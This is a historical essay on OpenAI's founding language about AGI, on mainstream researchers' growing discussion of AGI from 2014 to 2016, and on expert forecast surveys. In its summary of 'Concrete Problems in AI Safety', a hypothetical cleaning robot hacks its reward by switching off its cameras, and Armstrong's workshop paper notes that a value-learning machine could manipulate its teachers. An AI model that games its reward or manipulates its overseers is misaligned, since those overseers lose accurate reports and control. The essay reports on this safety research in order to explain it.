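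Musk and Altman then exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs. Both drafts already used the phrase "digital intelligence", and neither mentioned general or strong AI. The published emails do not show anyone removing "AGI" or explaining why the announcement should avoid it. A likely reason is that the founders wanted the announcement to help them hire people from the main machine learning conferences, where researchers had rolled their eyes at talk of AGI a few years before. But the founders also used terms loosely among themselves, often writing just "AI" when they clearly meant something far beyond any existing system.

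The founders announced OpenAI during NIPS, the field's largest conference, when many of the people they hoped to hire were in one place. On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone who had agreed to join, and was "literally cornering people" at the conference. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay. Ilya Sutskever, whom the announcement named as research director, firmly committed only that day.

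### What the public read

OpenAI (2015) announced that its goal was to "advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, free from any need to make money. The phrase "human-level AI" appears twice later in the announcement. Brockman and Sutskever came close to defining AGI when they wrote that current systems were impressive but narrow, and that researchers would keep removing their limits until, "in the extreme case", machines reached "human performance on virtually every intellectual task".

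OpenAI's founders told the public that human-level AI was possible. They said it was as hard to imagine how much the technology could damage society as how much it could help. They did not forecast when it would arrive, because the field's "surprising history" made prediction hard. They recalled that researchers had once expected solving chess to lead to human-level intelligence, but the solution turned out to be a way of searching through huge numbers of moves.

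The announcement differed from the emails most in what OpenAI proposed to do. Altman had told Musk that the lab would create the first general AI. The announcement said that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and that OpenAI hoped to become one. A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI planned to be ready when somebody else succeeded. The announcement also did not mention Google or DeepMind as rivals, although the founders repeatedly worried about them in their emails.

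OpenAI's launch announcement was still bolder than the open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published eleven months earlier, which did not mention human-level AI. OpenAI's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist. By the end of 2015, respected academics were willing to put their names to a page that discussed machines matching people at nearly everything, as long as it did not promise such machines soon.

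Most people probably never read that far down the page. Musk had correctly predicted that the press would mostly quote the opening. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Higginbotham (2015) in Fortune both quoted the sentence about digital intelligence. Higginbotham described artificial intelligence as a technology used in self-driving cars, facial recognition and online advertising, all of which are narrow AI.

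### The billion dollars

Higginbotham began her report by writing that several technology giants had banded together "to invest $1 billion". The founders had chosen this figure less than three weeks earlier. On 22 November, Musk told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

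The announcement named the donors, who included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud computing business. They had "committed $1 billion", but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, which proved correct.

In February 2016, two months after the launch, Altman told Musk that the lab would need more than he had first budgeted. Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million from others. Over three years, these contributions would have totaled $105 million, close to the sum Musk had thought would sound hopeless.

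Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in total, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). About $12.7 million of this was rent for OpenAI's offices. The remaining $25 million or so equals five of the $5 million quarterly gifts he made in 2016 and 2017. His money manager held back the next gift in August 2017, while the founders were quarrelling over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI. In 2023 Musk wrote on social media that he had donated about $100 million.

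OpenAI (2024) wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Adding the court's figure for Musk to the other donors' $90 million gives at least $128 million, about an eighth of the billion.

The pledge may have been sincere. Musk could have afforded to honour it, and he took his smaller promises seriously enough to panic in July 2016, when he briefly thought his first gift had not gone through. "My credibility is at stake here," he wrote. But the founders chose the figure for the impression it would make, not to reflect what they planned to spend. Researchers deciding whether to leave Google for the new charity heard that it had a billion dollars in backing, while its revenue in 2016 was about $13 million, according to The Verge's summary of its tax return.

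### Openness as a way to recruit

OpenAI's name and announcement both suggested that it would share its work. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a complaint about this to his co-founders. The sender's name is blacked out in the email archive, but The Verge identifies him as Demis Hassabis. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous". He said he would like to hear Musk's answer to those arguments.

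Sutskever replied to his colleagues within the hour. He explained that the worry was about a "hard takeoff", the sudden jump in ability that Bostrom had described. If that happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

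OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. The email also shows that the founders took AGI seriously enough to plan for a time when their results would be too dangerous to publish. Until then, they would share them, partly because researchers like to publish.

They did not keep the first half of this plan secret. In March 2016, when a Wired fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted an answer saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The launch announcement had also hinted at this. In the copy Conn (2015) posted on the Future of Life Institute's website that day, in *OpenAI Announced*, AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review quoted the same words. The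 version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". Neither the announcement nor Brockman's draft mentioned recruitment as a reason for openness.

### How near the founders thought it was

Musk and Sutskever disagreed about this in February 2016, a few weeks after DeepMind published its first AlphaGo results. Musk wrote on 19 February that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. He did not define "deep mind", but in context he must have meant something like AGI. He was surprised that AI researchers were taking so long to work out how a machine could form concepts, which did not sound "super hard" to him. Linking many deep neural networks together seemed to him at least a key part of the answer.

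Sutskever, who had spent his career on neural networks, answered that concepts were only one of the obstacles to "full human level AI". Machines would also have to learn without labelled examples, apply what they learned on one task to others, and keep learning throughout their lifetimes. They were still "doing pretty badly with language". He wrote that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas" and that he could not tell whether computers were also too slow.

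Musk's estimate roughly matches his public warning in November 2014 of something seriously dangerous within five to ten years, so he seems to have made similar forecasts in public and in private. But he told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and he was urging them to hire faster, so he may have made the estimate high on purpose. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

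Sutskever's reply is closer to the cautious announcement he had helped write. The public wording therefore fairly described what Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, believed about timing, though OpenAI's largest donor was much more alarmed.

Sutskever later became more hopeful. In July 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". This depended on having the right algorithm, which he thought would take a further two to four years to find. He still listed several missing ideas. In the same message he asked for more computers and warned that the lab would eventually need large amounts of capital.

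### When OpenAI started to write "AGI"

In the emails The Verge quotes, a founder first uses the abbreviation "AGI" in April 2016. Musk was writing to ask Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. He described the lab as a non-profit "with the goal of developing safe AGI" and added that he hoped it was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". The same month, in a comment written for The New York Times on why he and the others had created OpenAI, Musk referred only to "the advent of AI" and the need to keep any one company or person from controlling it.

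The Verge's list also appears to include a much earlier use of the term, in articles of incorporation filed on 8 December 2015, three days before the launch. According to the list, they give OpenAI's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". If that were right, the founders would have put AGI in a legal document but left it out of their announcement.

But the certificate that OpenAI filed in Delaware that day has different wording. OpenAI included a copy with its 2017 registration in California. The clause stating its specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", with no mention of AGI. The judge quoted the same clause in her 2026 order as the founders' purpose in setting up OpenAI. The AGI wording comes from amended articles of 23 April 2020, according to a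 footnote in an open letter by Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. Restated articles normally repeat the date of the original filing, which may explain why the AGI wording has been dated to 2015.

The purpose clause also differs on how OpenAI would share its technology. In 2015 OpenAI undertook to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but in the later version it would only seek to "distribute" the technology.

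OpenAI publicly adopted the term "AGI" in its charter in April 2018. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said it would try to build AGI directly. In the mission statements in its tax filings, OpenAI used "digital intelligence" until 2021, when it switched to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", according to Simon Willison, who compared the statements year by year.

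| Date | Document | Main reader | Words for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman's plan | Musk | "the first general AI" |
| November 2015 | Musk's email on the lab's structure | Altman | "strong AI" |
| 8 December 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | State of Delaware | "technology related to artificial intelligence" |
| 11 December 2015 | Launch announcement | Researchers and the public | "digital intelligence", "human-level AI" |
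| April 2016 | Musk's request for a supercomputer | Nvidia's chief executive | "safe AGI" |
| August 2017 | Charity registration | State of California | "digital intelligence", "safe AI technology" |
| April 2018 | Charter | The public | "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" |
| April 2020 | Amended articles | State of Delaware | "artificial general intelligence" |

People have since added the newer term "AGI" to accounts of OpenAI's founding. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the lab grew out of a kitchen-table conversation "about how to develop AGI" for the good of humanity. A judge wrote that the founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence. Altman wrote "AI" in his email, though he almost certainly meant AGI.

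## When did mainstream researchers begin to discuss AGI seriously?

AI researchers began to discuss AGI openly between late 2014 and the end of 2016. In the autumn of 2014, well-known researchers started giving reporters their views on it. In November 2015, three people at Facebook published a plan for building general-purpose intelligent machines. The next month NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, held a symposium whose topics included the long-term future of AI. In October 2016, the White House published a definition of AGI and an opinion on how far away it was.

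The date could also be put at July 2009, when the AAAI panel presented highlights of its sceptical conclusions at IJCAI, since the panel had taken the idea seriously enough to study it for months. If discussion counts as serious only once researchers expect results, the date would be after 2016, because almost none of the people quoted below expected AGI soon.

### What eight leading researchers thought

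Stuart Russell raised the subject long before it was popular. The textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, first published in the mid-1990s, included a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. In November 2014, he argued on the website Edge.org that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious or malicious, if it were very good at making decisions in pursuit of a goal that differed from what people want.

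Russell gave no date for AGI, but he warned against trusting experts who ruled it out. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a great scientist can be wrong about his own field, but not how often this happens. In AI, the famous mistaken predictions, such as Minsky's in 1970, had mostly been too optimistic.

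Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite view that same month, writing on his company's blog that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with the enormous job of building a machine with its own intentions. In his later essay, Brooks illustrated how hard such problems are with the example of a tiny worm. Researchers know how all 302 of its neurons connect but still cannot simulate much of what it does.

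Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor who had trained many leading machine learning researchers, had discussed the subject a few weeks earlier in an October 2014 interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He thought scientists understood too little about the brain to use it as a guide to building intelligent machines. He expected computers to gain abilities in speech, vision and language slowly, and doubted there would ever be a single moment when people would want to announce the arrival of a new intelligent being. On this view, "When will AGI arrive?" is a badly framed question, which is a different objection from saying that AGI is far off.

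Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was sceptical of deep learning but not of AGI. In November 2012, weeks after the ImageNet result, he wrote in The New Yorker that deep learning had no obvious way to represent causes or draw logical inferences, and that a better ladder does not necessarily get you to the moon. In October 2013 he wrote in the same magazine that machines would probably be smarter than people at just about everything before the end of the century, and that the risks already deserved thought.

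Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, told IEEE Spectrum in February 2015 that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth, so a few years of fast progress don't guarantee more. In March 2016, after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake is unsupervised learning, in which a system works out how the world behaves by observing it, without labels or rewards. Supervised learning, from labelled examples, is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Researchers could make the icing and the cherry but not the cake, and until they could, he thought it was too early even to think about reaching "true AI". AlphaGo had used only supervised learning, from human moves, and reinforcement learning, from winning and losing.

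Yoshua Bengio told Popular Science in January 2015 that most people did not realize how primitive AI systems were. He said researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter that month and was advising OpenAI by December, so he was willing to publicly associate with people who were far more excited or alarmed than he was.

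In a widely quoted remark in March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In November 2016 he gave managers this rule of thumb in the Harvard Business Review: if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. Such tasks make up a great deal of paid work, but AI that could do them would still fall far short of AGI.

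In May 2015, Geoffrey Hinton told The Guardian that computers would have something like common sense within a decade. The New Yorker reported that year that he had told Nick Bostrom he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", and that he thought governments would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he continued the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

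### Far off, or not worth discussing?

Journalists' usual division of these people into believers and sceptics hides most of what they disagreed about. Hinton thought AGI was at least 55 years away but would probably go badly. Marcus expected it this century but thought the most popular method would not be enough. LeCun considered talk of true AI premature, while some of the staff at the laboratory he ran were planning how to build it.

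Ng and Russell disagreed most directly about whether to work on the dangers of AGI, and they could have done so even if they had agreed on when it would arrive. Ng's comparison works if people will have plenty of time to deal with the problem once they see it coming. Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there. Researchers were already trying to build intelligent machines, so he considered safety part of the project from the beginning. The answer depends on how long it would take to make AGI safe compared with how much warning people would get, and nobody in 2015 had a good estimate of either.

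All of these eight people except Marcus made the remarks described here, or the first of them, in the eight months from October 2014 to May 2015. This is a selection of well-known statements, so the clustering may partly reflect what people later chose to quote. Another reason for it is that after Bostrom's book and the warnings from Musk and Hawking, reporters asked AI researchers for a response, and most of the seven were answering journalists. Researchers who had avoided AGI for years may therefore have begun discussing it in public because outsiders were afraid of it, which helps explain why so many of them talked about killer robots and so few about how to build a general machine.

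### A plan for teaching a general-purpose machine

Brooks says that AI researchers always wanted general intelligence, and some did state that goal in their papers. In 2007, Bengio and LeCun opened a paper on deep learning by calling perception, reasoning and other intelligent behaviour a long-term goal of machine learning. But the rest of the paper was about learning algorithms.

Eight years later, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) devoted a whole paper to the goal, *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*. They complained that the field had spent decades on narrow problems that "do not address the overarching goal of developing general-purpose intelligent machines". All three worked at Facebook, and Tomas Mikolov was already well known for a method of representing words as lists of numbers. They proposed a kind of school for a learning program.

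The program, called the Learner, would start out in something like a text-based adventure game, where it could send and receive only strings of symbols. A scripted Teacher would set tasks and give rewards of +1 or −1. A scripted Environment would respond to the Learner's commands, reporting, for example, that it had moved one square or that there was an apple in front of it.

Lessons would begin with almost nothing:

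1. The Teacher asks for the order "I move". The Learner produces gibberish and earns nothing until it happens to send those words to the Environment.
2. The Teacher now gives a reward only if the command works. If a wall is in the way, repeating the right words is no longer enough, so the Learner has to notice what its words do.
3. The Teacher rewards the Learner for moving twice and tells it "this is called move two times". After a few such lessons, the Learner should be able to turn left three times without special training.
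4. The Teacher asks for an apple. The Learner can wander about at random, or it can find out that asking the Teacher for directions is quicker.

Each skill was meant to make the next one easier to learn. To test this, Mikolov and colleagues would count how many new tasks a program mastered in a fixed time that included its failed attempts. A program that had only memorized thousands of answers would do badly because the tasks would keep changing. Unlike DeepMind's Atari system, the Learner was supposed to use what it learned in one task on the next. Once a Learner could pick up new skills quickly, the researchers would connect it to people and the internet. They imagined a young scientist asking it what the most promising way to cure cancer was and how she could start to contribute.

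The paper described a test more fully than a machine that could pass it. Mikolov and colleagues guessed that the machine would need a memory that could grow and the ability to represent any algorithm, but they called current methods "far from adequate". They made no forecast, writing only that with powerful hardware and so much data available, "the times should be ripe". *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), which assessed such plans, described this one as "devoid of concrete suggestions" for some of the critical elements.

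They also thanked LeCun for stimulating discussions. His public doubts about true AI evidently did not stop his own staff from working towards it. This is some evidence that by late 2015 researchers at a leading company could publish such a plan without embarrassing their boss.

### What deep learning lacked

The next spring, four cognitive scientists approached the same goal by starting from human cognition. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) set out what they thought a machine would need. One of the four, Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, had reportedly disagreed with Shane Legg's forecast for AGI but evidently did not object to the aim.

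They distinguished learning to recognize patterns from learning to build models. A system that recognizes patterns finds features that predict the right label or the best move. A system that builds models learns what causes what, and can then explain what it sees, imagine alternatives, and plan. Deep learning had succeeded at pattern recognition, but they considered model building central to human thought.

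Lake and colleagues began their list of what AI systems lacked with abilities that babies have. Infants know that objects are solid and go on existing when out of sight, and that other people have goals. Older learners combine familiar parts into new ideas and use what they learned on one task to learn the next one faster. Lake and colleagues accepted that a machine might learn some of these abilities instead of having them all programmed by hand, as long as it ended up with them.

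"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" used AlphaGo as its best example of how differently machines and people learn. By the paper's estimate, AlphaGo had learned from 100 million games or more, while Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 in his life. The paper also pointed out that Go has many variants, including games on larger boards, on boards with holes, or under a rule that the first player to capture a stone wins. A good player can adjust to any of these after hearing the rules, but AlphaGo's programmers would have had to change the program and retrain it for many of them.

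This showed more about how AlphaGo learned than about how far away AGI was. A machine that needs two thousand times as much practice as a person could still become very capable if practice is easy to provide. Lake and colleagues knew that some researchers hoped deep learning would reach AGI with enough data, rich enough tasks and far more computing power. They thought the hope deserved exploring but were "not sure it is a realistic one". Evolution had tried out countless brain structures over millions of years, whereas training a neural network only adjusts the weights within a structure that researchers have chosen.

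### Safety without superintelligence

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper that made AI safety look like ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody had intended. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices:

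| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route to the mess |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its cameras, because it earns its reward by seeing no mess |
| Limited supervision | Throw away somebody's phone, because it cannot keep asking what is rubbish |
| Unsafe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

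Bostrom's paperclip machine has something like the first two problems on a cosmic scale. Amodei and colleagues cited his book but thought that such scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that researchers could study accidents productively without them. They proposed experiments a graduate student could run, such as training a program to move a block across a room full of vases without telling it to avoid the vases.

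"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses the older safety organizations near the end, under the heading "Futurist Community". Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with studying several of the same issues "at a more philosophical level", a polite way of keeping some distance. Yet the two groups overlapped. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Paul Christiano, one of its six authors, and the paper's acknowledgments list Legg, Ilya Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy among those who gave comments. Some of the donors' money had therefore supported work on a paper that mainstream researchers could read without forming an opinion about superintelligence.

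The Facebook paper had general intelligence as its goal. Lake and colleagues came close, since they wanted machines that learn and think like people, but they restricted their advice to researchers who take human thought as a model. *Concrete Problems* did not have that goal, and somebody who thought AGI impossible could use all of it. The subject had become respectable before the term "AGI" did, and none of the three teams called its subject by that name. They wrote of "general-purpose intelligent machines", "human-like" learning, and accidents in machine learning systems.

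### AGI at the main conferences

It is harder to say when conferences began to discuss AGI seriously, because a large conference has both a main programme, where reviewers choose the papers, and workshops that small groups propose and run. Researchers discussed AGI in the workshops first. In January 2015, a workshop at AAAI's annual conference included a paper by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute about machines that learn their values from people. Armstrong pointed out that such a machine could have a reason to manipulate the people teaching it.

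NIPS followed in Montreal in December 2015, the same week that OpenAI announced its founding. One symposium there, "Algorithms Among Us", dealt mainly with privacy, jobs, military robots and legal liability, but Bostrom also spoke. A parallel symposium, "Brains, Minds and Machines", took its name from a research centre funded by the US National Science Foundation. The centre also supported the work of Lake and colleagues.

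A year later in Barcelona, Mikolov and several colleagues ran a NIPS workshop on machine intelligence that took up the aims of their roadmap. LeCun gave the conference's opening lecture and repeated his cake analogy to an audience of thousands. He explained why machines were still far from human intelligence, but he treated the gap as a research problem and told the audience which part to work on. By Legg's account, researchers in 2010 had walked away from conversations about human-level AI.

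None of this changed how most people at NIPS spent their time. Researchers still got papers accepted largely by beating earlier scores on standard tasks, as they had in the benchmarking era, and they could skip the symposium with Bostrom on its programme.

### Two official reports in the autumn of 2016

The first large report came from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Horvitz and his wife had endowed the study, and he modelled it on the AAAI panel he had set up in 2008. A 17-member panel led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas wrote the report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, which appeared in September 2016. The panel included Brooks and Oren Etzioni.

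The panel considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had developed a machine with long-term goals of its own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to in the near future. It also found that no "general purpose" AI existed, because each application still took years of specialized work.

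In one place the panel went further than most sceptics, who had denied only that AGI was near. It wrote that there was no race of superhuman robots "on the horizon or probably even possible". Its overview gives no argument for doubting that something beyond AGI could exist. The remark about robots was a response to films, so the panel may not have meant it as a considered scientific judgement. The panel also had a reason to be reassuring, because it openly worried that public fear and suspicion could slow AI down or drive it underground.

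The official view among senior American AI researchers hardly changed between 2009 and 2016. The 2009 panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and the 2016 panel was at least as dismissive, even after the ImageNet, Atari and AlphaGo results.

The White House was more willing to use the enthusiasts' vocabulary in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 12 October 2016. Officials had held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information, according to insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One workshop covered safety and control, and MIRI sent in comments.

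The White House committee defined "General AI", or AGI, as a system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It concluded that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", according to the translation-industry news site Slator. The committee described this as the consensus of private-sector experts and said it agreed. The US government's first prominent forecast for AGI was therefore cautious and came largely from industry. It matches the one DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman gave in London two months later.

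The committee thought fears about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, because the government ought to do much the same things whether or not the fears were justified. But it also recommended "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes that passage and calls the result "very promising". MIRI, which academics had mostly ignored, could now cite a government document that discussed its subject.

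Others thought the White House had been too timid. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a line comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought AI should instead be compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected, without offering evidence, that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm anyone.

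On 20 December 2016, the White House published a follow-up report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. The report described machines with broad, human-level intelligence as very unlikely within 20 years, but predicted that machines would "reach and exceed human performance on more and more tasks" over that time. Economists and officials could plan for this progress without resolving any questions about AGI.

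### Counting the words

A yearly count of how often people wrote "AGI" would be a better guide than a list of events. The closest equivalent for newspapers is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* by Fast and Horvitz (2016). They collected more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph and judged whether it was about AI, how optimistic it was, and which hopes or fears it expressed.

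The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after the AI winter began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. By 2016 it was more than four times the 2009 level, according to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, an article about the study. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout.

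Fast and Horvitz did not know what caused the rise, but they noted that it followed new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel's meeting at Asilomar. Horvitz had chaired the panel, which wanted to calm the public. If the story contributed, the panel helped to start a boom in coverage. Newspaper coverage of AI was already rising three years before the ImageNet result and five years before most of the researchers above gave their views on AGI.

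The study's closest measure of interest in AGI is the fear of losing control of AI. The share of AI articles mentioning this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years, and Fast and Horvitz found a similar increase in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015. But the newspaper mentioned the fear only 231 times in thirty years. A paragraph was counted if even one worker marked it as mentioning the fear, and when the researchers checked that rule on fears about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marks were wrong. They took the trend to suggest that more of the public thought dangerous AI might soon be possible. The trend is stronger evidence of what journalists chose to write about, and in 2014 and 2015 they could quote Musk and Hawking.

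There seems to be no good count of research papers that discuss AGI. Brooks went through the publications of an institute near San Francisco that works on making AGI safe, evidently MIRI, and found 93 items since 2001, of which 36 were predictions of when AGI would arrive. These figures show how small the AGI community was, but they leave out the mainstream conferences, where the shift to serious discussion among mainstream researchers would have to appear.

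Searching conference papers for "AGI" would not fix this. The search would miss the Facebook roadmap's stated goal, because Mikolov and colleagues used other words for it. It would also return *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which avoids the subject but lists a paper called "The AGI Containment Problem" in its bibliography.

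## What did surveys show researchers expected?

Few mainstream researchers wrote about AGI, but four surveys between 2009 and 2016 recorded when researchers expected machines to match or surpass people. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) surveyed people at an AGI conference. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) put the same questions to AGI enthusiasts and to famous AI researchers. In 2016 Oren Etzioni polled the fellows of AAAI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at NIPS and ICML, the two main machine learning conferences.

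| Survey | People asked | Replies | What the machine must do | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and colleagues, March 2009 | Attendees of an AGI conference | 21 (response rate unknown) | Pass the Turing test | Even chance by 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, December 2012 | Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | Do most professions as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2040 |
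| Müller and Bostrom, May 2013 | The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | The same | Even chance by 2050 |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | AAAI fellows | 80 of 193 (41%) | Far surpass the best human minds in nearly every field | 7.5% within 25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2061 |
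| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | Some of the same 352 | A subset | Do every job better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2138 |

An even chance of AGI by 2050 leaves an even chance that it will not have arrived by then, so these years are not predictions of when it will arrive. The dates from the first two surveys are medians, with half the answers earlier and half later. Averages would be much later. Among all 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median was 2040 and the average was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000. Neither figure includes the 4% who ticked "never" for an even chance. For a 90% chance, 16.5% ticked "never".

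Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. The averaged curve reached 10% in 2025. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts' fuller account of the results, gives 2057 as the median answer to the version of the question closest to Müller and Bostrom's.

### AGI enthusiasts and other AI researchers

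The 2009 survey, held in Washington, asked about other milestones besides the Turing test. The median date was 2030 for AI passing a third-grader's exams and 2045 for AI doing Nobel-quality science. Participants were also asked how $100 billion in funding for AGI research would change their estimates, though a typo gave some of them a figure of $1 billion. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the money moved their dates by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on a few dedicated people having the right ideas, and several feared that so much money would slow it down. Doubting the value of funding was probably their worst misjudgement, since the most capable later systems needed enormous computing budgets.

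Goertzel and colleagues concluded from a survey of 21 people at a conference for AGI researchers that expecting human-level AGI soon was "not a fringe belief". A small survey at such a conference is weak evidence for that. In a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41% said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that machines never would. Goertzel and colleagues nevertheless thought that their results broadly agreed with this poll.

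Müller and Bostrom surveyed AGI enthusiasts and mainstream researchers separately. In 2012, they chose to ask about "high-level machine intelligence", a new phrase, because they thought the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level" would provoke resistance or link the questionnaire with particular groups.

The AGI attendees and the most-cited authors differed by only ten years on when there would be an even chance of such a machine, but they disagreed much more about what would follow. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within the following 30 years, while the median cited author gave 50%. On average, the attendees put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, and the cited authors put it at 8%.

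People often quote the survey's overall median of 2040 as the view of AI experts. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and that the largest group came from the AGI conferences. The remaining respondents had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI or belonged to a Greek AI association.

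The gap between AGI researchers and others is wider in public predictions. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median of 2033 for AGI researchers' predictions since 2000, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered three explanations. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it. They may also underestimate how long their own project will take, as most people do. Or they may know something that others have not noticed, in which case they deserve more attention than other researchers. Grace could not distinguish between these explanations using the data, but found it hard to believe that self-selection had no effect. DeepMind, where Shane Legg sounded out job candidates about AGI, probably gathered optimists in the same way.

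People who publish predictions give earlier dates for AGI than similar people who answer surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. A funder or journalist who relied on public statements would therefore have thought researchers expected AGI sooner than they actually did.

### Who chose to reply

Most people in every group except the AGI attendees did not answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. People who find the subject silly have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, told the surveyors that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check whether non-response had skewed the results, they pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. Two of the three were among the most-cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than their group's median, but two people are too few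 to conclude much from.

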